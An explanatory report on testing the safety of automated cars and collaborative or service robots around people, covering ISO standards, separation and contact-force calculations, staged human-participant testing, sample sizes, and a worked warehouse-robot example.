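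Consumer Reports warns that a safety case adopted without an approval authority may become a document in which a manufacturer declares its own product safe and nobody checks the claim. It proposes independent review by NHTSA or outside experts.

### Risk assessment for industrial robots

ISO 10218:2025, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot's manufacturer and another for the integrator, the company that sets the robot up in a workplace. It replaced the 2011 edition and incorporated ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people.

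The integrator begins by describing the task, the space and everyone who will enter it, including cleaners and maintenance staff. It then lists the hazards, which must include those from foreseeable misuse, such as reaching over a barrier to free a jammed part. For each hazard, it estimates how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. It must try to remove the hazard by design first, then add guards or sensors, and rely on instructions only for the risk that remains.

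The standard does not require the integrator to watch workers before deciding which misuse is foreseeable. This is a weakness because the people who write the assessment may not know which shortcuts save time. At the Ajin plant in Alabama, workers habitually entered robot cells without lockout. An assessor would have seen this within an hour of watching them, but one who read only the plant's written procedure would have concluded that they cut the power first.

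### A separation distance, worked through

One way to protect people without a fence is speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track how close a person is, and the robot slows or stops before they can touch. The 2016 specification gives the formula for the smallest safe distance, which can be simplified to:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r is the robot's. T_r is the system's reaction time, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is the distance it travels while braking. C is how far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

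Suppose the sensor and controls react in 0.2 seconds, and the arm then slows by 5 m/s every second. If the sensors don't measure the person's speed, the usual assumption is 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. C is 0.85 metres, about the length of an arm, and Z is 0.12 metres. For an arm moving at 1 m/s, braking takes 0.2 seconds and 0.1 metres:

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.85 + 0.12 = 1.91 m

| Robot speed | Person's approach | Robot's movement | Reach and errors | Distance needed |
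|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.06 m | 0.97 m | 1.43 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.30 m | 0.97 m | 1.91 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.96 m | 0.80 m | 0.97 m | 2.73 m |

Slowing the arm from 1 m/s to 0.25 m/s shortens the separation distance by only about half a metre, because most of that distance allows for the person walking towards the arm. The assumed walking speed is therefore important. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 0.56 metres more than someone walking at the assumed speed before the 1 m/s arm stopped, and could reach it while it was still moving.

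Engineers measure the stopping time and distance on the real robot, with its heaviest load and at full speed. They normally represent the person with a standard walking speed and a test object. Under the standard for driverless industrial trucks, for example, testers check the sensors with a cylinder lying down to represent a body and one standing to represent a leg. The cylinders test detection well, but they don't test human behavior, such as reaching under a raised fork to pull out a strip of plastic.

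### Limits on force and pressure

In other workplaces, the robot may touch people as long as the contact is mild enough. The 2016 specification sets limits for each part of the body. They are lower when the robot traps someone against a surface than when it bumps into someone who can move away:

| Part of the body | Force limit when trapped | Force limit in a brief impact |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No contact acceptable |
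| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Forearm | 160 N | 320 N |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N |

A force of 140 N is roughly the weight of a 14 kg object. Pressure has separate limits because a sharp edge concentrates the force. At the breastbone, the limit is 120 N/cm² when the person is trapped and 240 N/cm² in a brief impact. In such an impact, a tool with a contact area of 0.5 cm² would reach the pressure limit at a force of 120 N, well below the force limit of 280 N.

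The specification also gives a formula for estimating a safe speed before anyone builds the cell:

highest speed = force limit ÷ √(combined mass × stiffness of the body part)

The combined mass is 1 ÷ (1/body mass + 1/robot mass). For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m. If the moving parts of the robot and its load count as 15 kg, the combined mass is 10.9 kg and the highest speed is 280 ÷ √(10.9 × 25,000), or about 0.54 m/s.

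Testers then measure the contact using a device in place of the person. It has a spring as stiff as the relevant part of the body, a soft cover that imitates flesh, a force sensor, and a pressure-sensing film or sensor. They put it where the risk assessment predicts a collision and run the robot's actual program. The first half second counts as the impact, and any force that continues after that counts as trapping.

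The pressure limits come largely from an earlier German study in which researchers pressed on 29 points of the body in 100 healthy adult volunteers until the pressure began to hurt. It is sensible to then test with a device, because it gives repeatable results and people in thousands of factories don't have to serve as test subjects. But healthy adults may not represent older or ill people, such as the users of care robots. A mild bump can also startle a worker into another machine or off a ladder, which a force sensor would not register.

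### Humanoids and service robots

The usual stopping requirements fit humanoids poorly, because a humanoid that loses power may fall over. Since 2025, ISO has been developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. Until it is finished, manufacturers have to combine existing standards with their own risk assessment. Many keep people away from the robot, so they don't test whether it is safe around them.

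The standard ISO 13482 has covered care and service robots since 2014, including mobile servants and robots that help people to stand or walk. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more broadly. Like ISO 10218, it centres on risk assessment, and a companion report describes physical tests for hazards such as collisions and loss of stability. These tests would not show whether a robot could persuade a patient to take the wrong medicine, because testing for that kind of over-reliance requires a person.

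### Fixed pass marks and their alternatives

A minority of requirements involve ordinary people before a product goes on sale:

| Requirement | Main evidence | Part played by ordinary people |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157 | Track tests and documents | No set number of participants |
| Regulation 171 | Audit, track and road tests, monitoring in use | Certain only after sale |
| Regulation 185 | Safety case, simulation, track and road tests | Draft guidance recommends representative users |
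| Euro NCAP and IIHS monitoring tests | Scripted behaviour and documents | Trained testers replace them |
| Robot separation distance | Calculation and measured stopping | A standard walking speed replaces them |
| Robot contact limits | Force and pressure sensors | Volunteers helped to set the limits |

EU rules for drowsiness warnings are an exception because they set a fixed pass mark for tests with people. Manufacturers must test the warning with at least ten participants, in a car or a simulator, and it must detect more than 40% of the episodes in which they become very sleepy. The low mark, which lets a system miss more than half of these episodes and still pass, reflects how difficult they are to detect.

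Fixed pass marks make it possible to compare products and to fail one. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes "soft" requirements, such as aiming to hold a stable position in the lane, for which the rules set no strict measure. The manufacturer demonstrates how the system responds and argues that the response is good enough. Consumer Reports considers comparison with a careful human driver insufficient without objective criteria. Without fixed pass marks, two authorities could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence.

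The designers of the UN rules deliberately chose to rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to Japan's representative, whose explanation is recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). An automated vehicle meets far more situations than any list of tests could contain, and a manufacturer can tune its product to a known list. A pass mark can also stay in force after newer evidence has made it outdated. BlueCruise's timer would have passed a rule whose only requirement was that no single look away from the road exceed 5 seconds.

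The argument against fixed pass marks is strongest for driving in open traffic and weakest for quantities such as contact force, stopping distance or the delay before a warning. These are easy to measure and fairly directly linked to harm, so a manufacturer gains little by meeting only the letter of the rule.

Human performance falls between these cases. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, points out that a vehicle's technical ability to drive does not ensure that an everyday driver can operate it safely. A limit on takeover time would be easy to check but could reward hasty takeovers like those in the BMW simulator. A limit on the share of representative users who fail to take over safely would measure safety more directly. Because a company could otherwise pass by testing 30 of its own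 engineers on an empty road, regulators would have to specify the situations, the users and the number of participants.

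## Designing human-interaction tests for each stage of evaluation

Regulations leave developers to make most decisions about tests with people, including the choice of participants, situations and pass marks. For cars, they can draw on a guide from L3Pilot, a European research project in which more than 750 users tried 70 vehicles. The guide, *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2022), lists 155 questions for developers of Level 3 and Level 4 cars and assigns them to five phases.

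In the definition phase, developers describe the mistakes and misuse they can foresee. During design, experts try out a prototype. Before launch, developers use tests with drivers, expert assessments or both to confirm that people can cope with the car's faults and limits. After launch, developers watch for misuse, over-trust and fading skills. The guide sets no pass marks, and "no" can be an acceptable answer to a question if the team documents its reasons.

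Robot developers have less guidance. In May, Bagchi (2026), in *Call for Reviewers*, was still looking for people to check a draft guide to robot studies with human participants. Its planned chapters cover study design, the treatment of participants, measures and reporting. According to IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Design of Human Subjects Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*, the guide is mainly for new researchers, so companies probably won't be able to use it to decide when a robot is ready for a workplace. No published programme seems to cover a robot's tests with people at every stage from desk analysis to daily use.

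### What to measure

Two rates describe how well a person supervises a machine. The missed-intervention rate is the share of dangerous machine errors that the person fails to stop in time, and the needless-intervention rate is the share of correct machine actions that the person interrupts. These resemble the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance in laboratory experiments, but a missed intervention can have causes other than over-reliance, such as the person seeing the error but being too far from the stop button.

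It can be hard to tell whether an intervention was necessary. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024), 26 drivers recorded a reason after each takeover, and the possible reasons included personal preference, such as wanting to go faster. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) quotes an experienced supervisor who stepped in because a robot was navigating inefficiently, then admitted it might have corrected itself. Novices waited for clearer signs, such as the robot stopping. Testers should therefore ask for the reason immediately after an intervention and, where possible, simulate what the machine would have done next.

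Takeover quality is how well the person controls the machine after taking over. In a car, testers can record the shortest time to collision, the hardest braking, whether the driver checked the next lane, and how long the car took to stabilize. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) found no universally accepted threshold for a safe takeover time. Testers therefore have to set limits for each situation, and should do so before seeing any results.

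The safe-success rate introduced earlier covers the person and the machine together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sorts every trial into one of four outcomes, of which only safe successes count towards the rate:

| | No unacceptable violation | Unacceptable violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Task completed** | Safe success | Unsafe success |
| **Task not completed** | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |

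The survey also recommends splitting safe failures into justified stops and unnecessary ones, because a robot that stops whenever anyone enters the aisle is safe but useless. Testers should report the worst violation as well, since the violation rate counts a light bump the same as a crushed hand.

### Conditions for moving from one stage to the next

The tests with people run alongside the engineering stages described earlier, starting with task analysis during specification and continuing after the pilot. The published guides leave the exact limits to developers, but the conditions could look like this:

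| Stage | Question | Who takes part | Main measures | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task analysis | What could people do wrong, and who could get hurt? | Engineers and people who know the job | Foreseeable errors and their severity | Every error that could seriously injure someone has a safeguard or a planned test |
| Simulated people | Is the design safe if people respond late, wrongly or not at all? | Computer models | Collisions, contact force, time left to respond | Safety does not depend on unrealistically good responses |
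| Simulator or hidden operator | Do people understand the machine and choose the right action? | Volunteers who resemble future users | Missed and needless interventions, takeover quality | Results meet the limits set in advance |
| Real machine with injected faults | Can people handle a physical fault in time? | Protected volunteers with the training that users will get | The same measures, plus every time a safeguard had to act | The highest plausible rate of unsafe responses is acceptable |
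| Supervised pilot | Do people stay safe as they form habits? | Actual users and a supervisor | The four outcomes, near misses, shortcuts | Rates are acceptable and no longer getting worse |
| Monitoring in use | Does the earlier evidence still apply? | All users | Incidents, near misses, changes in behaviour | Use continues only while rates stay within the limits |

Before each stage with participants, the team also needs ethics board approval and a working way to stop the test. If a stage fails, the team changes the design and returns to the earliest stage whose results the change could affect.

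### Listing foreseeable errors

Analysts first break the job into steps. For each step, they ask what could happen if someone skipped it, did it too early or too late, did it to the wrong machine, or misunderstood what the machine was doing. They then check what would prevent each of those consequences. The analysis also has to cover deliberate misuse. For Level 3 cars, Hua and colleagues cite studies that documented people sleeping, leaving the driver's seat and driving under the influence.

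*Somatic Safety* (2025) describes an incident that shows why "the wrong machine" belongs on the list. Someone mistakenly played one robot arm's recorded movements on another arm. The two looked identical, but the second stood in a tighter space with raised seating. People nearby exchanged glances, shifted and made worried noises for about 40 seconds before someone pressed the emergency button. An analyst would have been too optimistic to assume that people would press it as soon as they saw a strange movement.

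To find shortcuts like those at the Ajin plant, analysts also need to watch people do the job. If the job doesn't exist yet, they can watch a similar one.

### Simulated people and their limits

A simulated person can be a set of equations that predicts when a driver will brake, or a language model that plays a user. Both let engineers run thousands of encounters without endangering anyone, but the human data used to build them can be narrow.

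*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) bases its model of the first seconds after a takeover on data from 41 people from a local university, aged 20 to 35 with an average age of 23. The model may describe young drivers well, but a developer would need other data to predict what a 70-year-old would do.

Users simulated by language models tend to be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and lacked realistic frustration, so the software under test succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and that such disparities grew with age.

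*Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a comparison with 45 people. Simulated users reproduced most differences in human behaviour, including those linked to trust and to preferences about interruption, but they spoke to the assistant far more often than the people did. All three comparisons used software assistants, so they do not show how well a simulated worker would predict a real worker's behaviour beside a moving robot arm. Frustration probably matters more there, because a frustrated worker may reach in before the arm has stopped.

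*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) checks simulated users by comparing their choices about when to rely on a machine against published results from people. Developers can do the same, and should also include simulated users designed to respond badly, such as one that never responds. If a design fails with simulated users, that is a good reason to change it, but a design that succeeds still needs testing with real participants.

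### Simulators, hidden operators and honest surprises

Real participants can first encounter the machine in a simulator, or work with a robot that a hidden person controls. The second method, called Wizard of Oz, lets a team test how people respond before the software exists.

In *RFM-HRI* (2026), a hidden operator ran a robotic cart that guided people to emergency medical supplies. Participants completed five trials in random order, and the robot failed in four. The whole interaction took seven or eight minutes. This is an efficient way to study how people react to failures, but participants soon learn to expect them, so it can't show whether people would notice a failure after a month without one.

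Emergency nurses were too busy to take part, so the participants were not clinicians. This common compromise limits the result, because a nurse who knows where everything is might ignore the robot's wrong directions, or might be too rushed to question them.

Whether to recruit trained or untrained people depends on who will use the machine. Car buyers may never read the manual, so testers need drivers who know only what a typical buyer would know. For a factory robot, testers need workers who have had only the training that the employer will provide. If bystanders can reach the robot, testers also need people with no training. Engineers can help find obvious faults early, but they know too much to stand in for users or bystanders.

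Measuring missed interventions requires surprising participants, which usually takes some deception, but the deception need not be harmful. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) told 60 people that a robot arm was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, the arm followed a script. The researchers paid everyone the maximum and explained the deception afterwards, with their ethics board's approval.

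Researchers can reasonably hide when a fault will occur and who causes it, but they should never hide a risk of injury. The consent form can warn participants that the machine may make mistakes and that the researchers will explain some details later. Participants should not go home believing that they hurt someone. An ethics board should ask whether employees can refuse to take part without consequences, and whether their managers will see individual results.

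### Injecting faults into a real machine

BMW injected faults into a car in real traffic near Phoenix, Arizona. Witt, Raisch and colleagues, in *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, describe how 20 drivers, 12 of them new to partial automation, used a simulated hands-free system at about 65 to 70 mph:

1. A trained safety driver sat in the passenger seat with extra pedals, mirrors and switches.
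2. At a predefined place, the safety driver checked that there were no vehicles nearby and no debris on the hard shoulder.
3. If the participant was attentive, the safety driver triggered a steering error that made the car drift towards the shoulder.
4. The first drift came with an urgent takeover request. The second, about 20 minutes of driving later, came without one.
5. Cameras recorded when the participant touched the wheel and began to steer.

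Every participant regained control. Reaction times ranged from 0.4 to 1.4 seconds and were longer without the warning. Some participants steered so hard that the safety driver helped steady the car, and several crossed the lane marking with one wheel. A test that recorded only crashes would have missed both problems.

The BMW test is good evidence that attentive drivers can correct this fault in light traffic. It provides no evidence about distracted drivers, because the safety driver never triggered a drift when the participant was inattentive. In interviews afterwards, 8 of the 18 participants, including 7 of the 11 newcomers, said the system had been responsible for driving. They still reacted quickly, but a driver with that belief might pay less attention after a month of use.

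Robot tests need similar protection. In *CALM* (2026), a humanoid approached 41 people, 27 of whom had never interacted with a robot. The researchers used fixed speed commands and preset arm positions, and kept a hardware emergency stop available. The fixed commands and positions sacrificed some realism but prevented a learned model from surprising participants at close range. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) addresses a related hazard, which is that people may jerk away from an unexpected movement. Testers should therefore remove anything a startled person could hit.

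The test should also include the user's other work, because other tasks made people miss failures in the flight simulation. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) first ran a four-legged robot without human help to find where it had difficulty. Twenty people then supervised the robot, judged whether each alert required intervention, and checked photographs of objects it had detected.

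### How many participants are enough

Many takeover studies are large enough to compare averages but too small to rule out rare failures. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) calculated that it needed about 34 participants to detect a medium-sized effect of the time budget and about 20 to compare displays. Reliable evidence about the slowest or most confused users requires many more participants.

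Suppose a share p of users would take over unsafely. The probability that n independent participants all take over safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, and for all but very small samples it is close to a simple rule:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of participants

Even if none of 60 people makes an unsafe takeover, the true rate could still be about 5%. The last column of the table below shows how often a design with a true rate of 1% would pass a test that allows no failures.

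| Participants | Upper limit if nobody fails | Chance that a design with a 1% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 82% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |

BMW's test with 20 participants thus showed only that fewer than about 15% of similar, attentive drivers would lose control. A 2009 European code for driver assistance, on which the L3Pilot guide builds, gives 20 successes out of 20 as an example of sufficient evidence for some faults. That may be acceptable for a rare, mild fault, but it seems far too weak for one that could kill someone.

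The last column also shows that a larger test is harder to pass. A design with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 74% chance of getting through 300 participants without a failure. If one of 60 people fails, the upper limit rises to about 7.7%, and a test planned to allow one failure would have needed 93 people to bring it down to 5%. Developers may be tempted to add participants after a failure until the result looks acceptable, so the team should fix both the sample size and the permitted number of failures beforehand.

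Participants also have to be independent. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), each person took over nine times. Twenty people who did this would produce 180 takeovers, but a careless person may be careless every time. A standard correction for repeated measurements is:

effective sample = people × takeovers each ÷ (1 + (takeovers each − 1) × correlation)

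If 20 people each perform nine takeovers, and the correlation between one person's takeovers is 0.5, the 180 takeovers provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. Participants also stop being surprised when takeovers are repeated. The first takeover after a long uneventful period is usually the most informative, so a developer who wants to study rare failures needs to test many people and expose each of them to only one fault.

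### Habits, pilots and software updates

A pilot should last until users' behaviour stops changing, which can take weeks, as it did with the Tesla drivers in the Massachusetts study. Even then, it may produce too few machine errors to measure how often users fail to intervene. Testers can solve this by bringing users back to a protected test area after several weeks of real work and injecting one fault there. By then users have established habits, and the fault can surprise them safely without adding false failures to their daily work.

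Once the product is in use, Cao and colleagues recommend collecting anonymous statistics on misuse and checking for long-term effects. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends recording near misses, unsafe successes, repeated retries and human corrections. A rise in any of these can reveal a problem before someone gets hurt.

Software updates can invalidate earlier test evidence even when they improve the machine. Zhao and colleagues treat the failure rate after a major update as a new unknown. Developers can carry over some confidence from the old version only if they can justify how the two rates are related. Updates can also invalidate evidence about user behavior, because users learn when a machine usually brakes, pauses or requests help, and they may keep relying on that pattern after an update removes it. Developers should therefore retest with experienced users as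 well as new ones, who haven't formed habits around the old version.

### Example: a mobile robot arm in a warehouse

One example is a wheeled robot with an arm that takes boxes from shelves. When a box gets stuck, the robot calls a worker, who frees the box and presses "resume". All figures in this example are invented.

**Task analysis.** In the original design, the arm automatically retries after 20 seconds. Analysts watch 12 workers clear 40 jams on the warehouse's existing machines, and in 14 cases the worker reaches in without switching the machine off. The engineers therefore remove the automatic retry. The most serious remaining error is pressing "resume" while a colleague is within the arm's reach on the other side.

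**Simulated people.** The engineers simulate 10,000 restarts in which a colleague is within reach of the arm and the worker never looks. At normal speed, the arm exceeds the contact limits 900 times. If it restarts at 0.25 m/s and stops on contact, it exceeds them 40 times, always by trapping someone against a shelf. The engineers adopt the slow restart, but a worker still has to check the other side.

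**Virtual reality.** Sixty volunteers each clear several jams, and a virtual colleague steps behind the robot before the last restart. The team has set a limit of one error in 30, where an error means restarting the arm with the colleague there. With a plain "resume" button, 11 of 30 people restart the arm. With a screen that first shows the far side and requires the worker to confirm that it is clear, 3 of 30 do. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the team keeps the screen, but three errors still exceed the limit. The team then moves the button to where the worker can see both sides, and none of 30 new volunteers restarts the arm.

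This stage uses a real arm with an injected fault. Sixty trained workers each spend two shifts with the robot and clear about 20 ordinary jams. Before one more restart, a tester places a dummy behind the robot without telling the worker. For safety, the arm moves slowly, the boxes are light, and an engineer holds a stop switch. Two workers press "resume", which fails the test because the team had decided to allow no failures. Both say that a shelf post hid the dummy. The team moves the button again and tests 60 different workers, because the first group now knows about the dummy. Nobody fails, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 5%.

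To decide whether 5% is low enough, the company estimates how often the situation will arise. It plans to use 40 robots, each with 10 jams a day on 250 days a year, which makes 100,000 jams. If a colleague is within reach in one jam out of 200, workers will face the situation 500 times a year:

500 × 5% = 25 unsafe restarts a year at the upper limit

Testing 300 workers without a failure would reduce this limit only to five unsafe restarts a year. The company instead adds a sensor that blocks the restart when it detects a person. If the sensor misses one person in 100, and its misses are unrelated to the workers' mistakes, the limit falls to one every four years. The team tests the sensor separately, including with people crouching or partly hidden by a shelf.

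**Supervised pilot.** Thirty workers use four robots for 12 weeks while a supervisor watches with a remote stop. They handle 2,400 jams:

| Outcome | Jams |
|---|---|
| Safe success | 2,160 |
| Safe failure, justified stop | 150 |
| Safe failure, needless stop | 66 |
| Unsafe success | 22 |
| Unsafe failure | 2 |

The safe-success rate is 90%. In all 24 unsafe cases, a worker reached in while the arm was still folding away. This happened twice in the first four weeks, six times in the next four and 16 times in the last four. The 16 cases were 2% of the final 800 jams, and the company had set a limit of 0.5% for the last four weeks, so the pilot fails. It would have passed if it had ended after four weeks, when the rate was 0.25%.

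Workers explain that waiting four seconds for the arm to fold feels like a waste of time. The engineers shorten the fold to one second and add a sensor that stops the arm when a hand comes near. After repeating the affected tests, they run the pilot for another eight weeks with the same workers, who are already in the habit of reaching in early. One worker does so during the first four weeks, and nobody does in the last four. The company then expands to 40 robots.

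**Monitoring in use.** A year later, an update makes the arm faster by removing a small upward movement at the start of each pick. Workers had learned to treat that movement as a warning. Before releasing the update, the company tests it at reduced speed with 20 experienced workers and 20 newcomers. Five experienced workers and one newcomer have a hand in the arm's path when it starts. The groups are too small to establish that experience caused the difference, but five out of 20 is reason enough to reject the update. The engineers restore the upward movement and repeat the test with 20 other experienced workers before releasing the new version.
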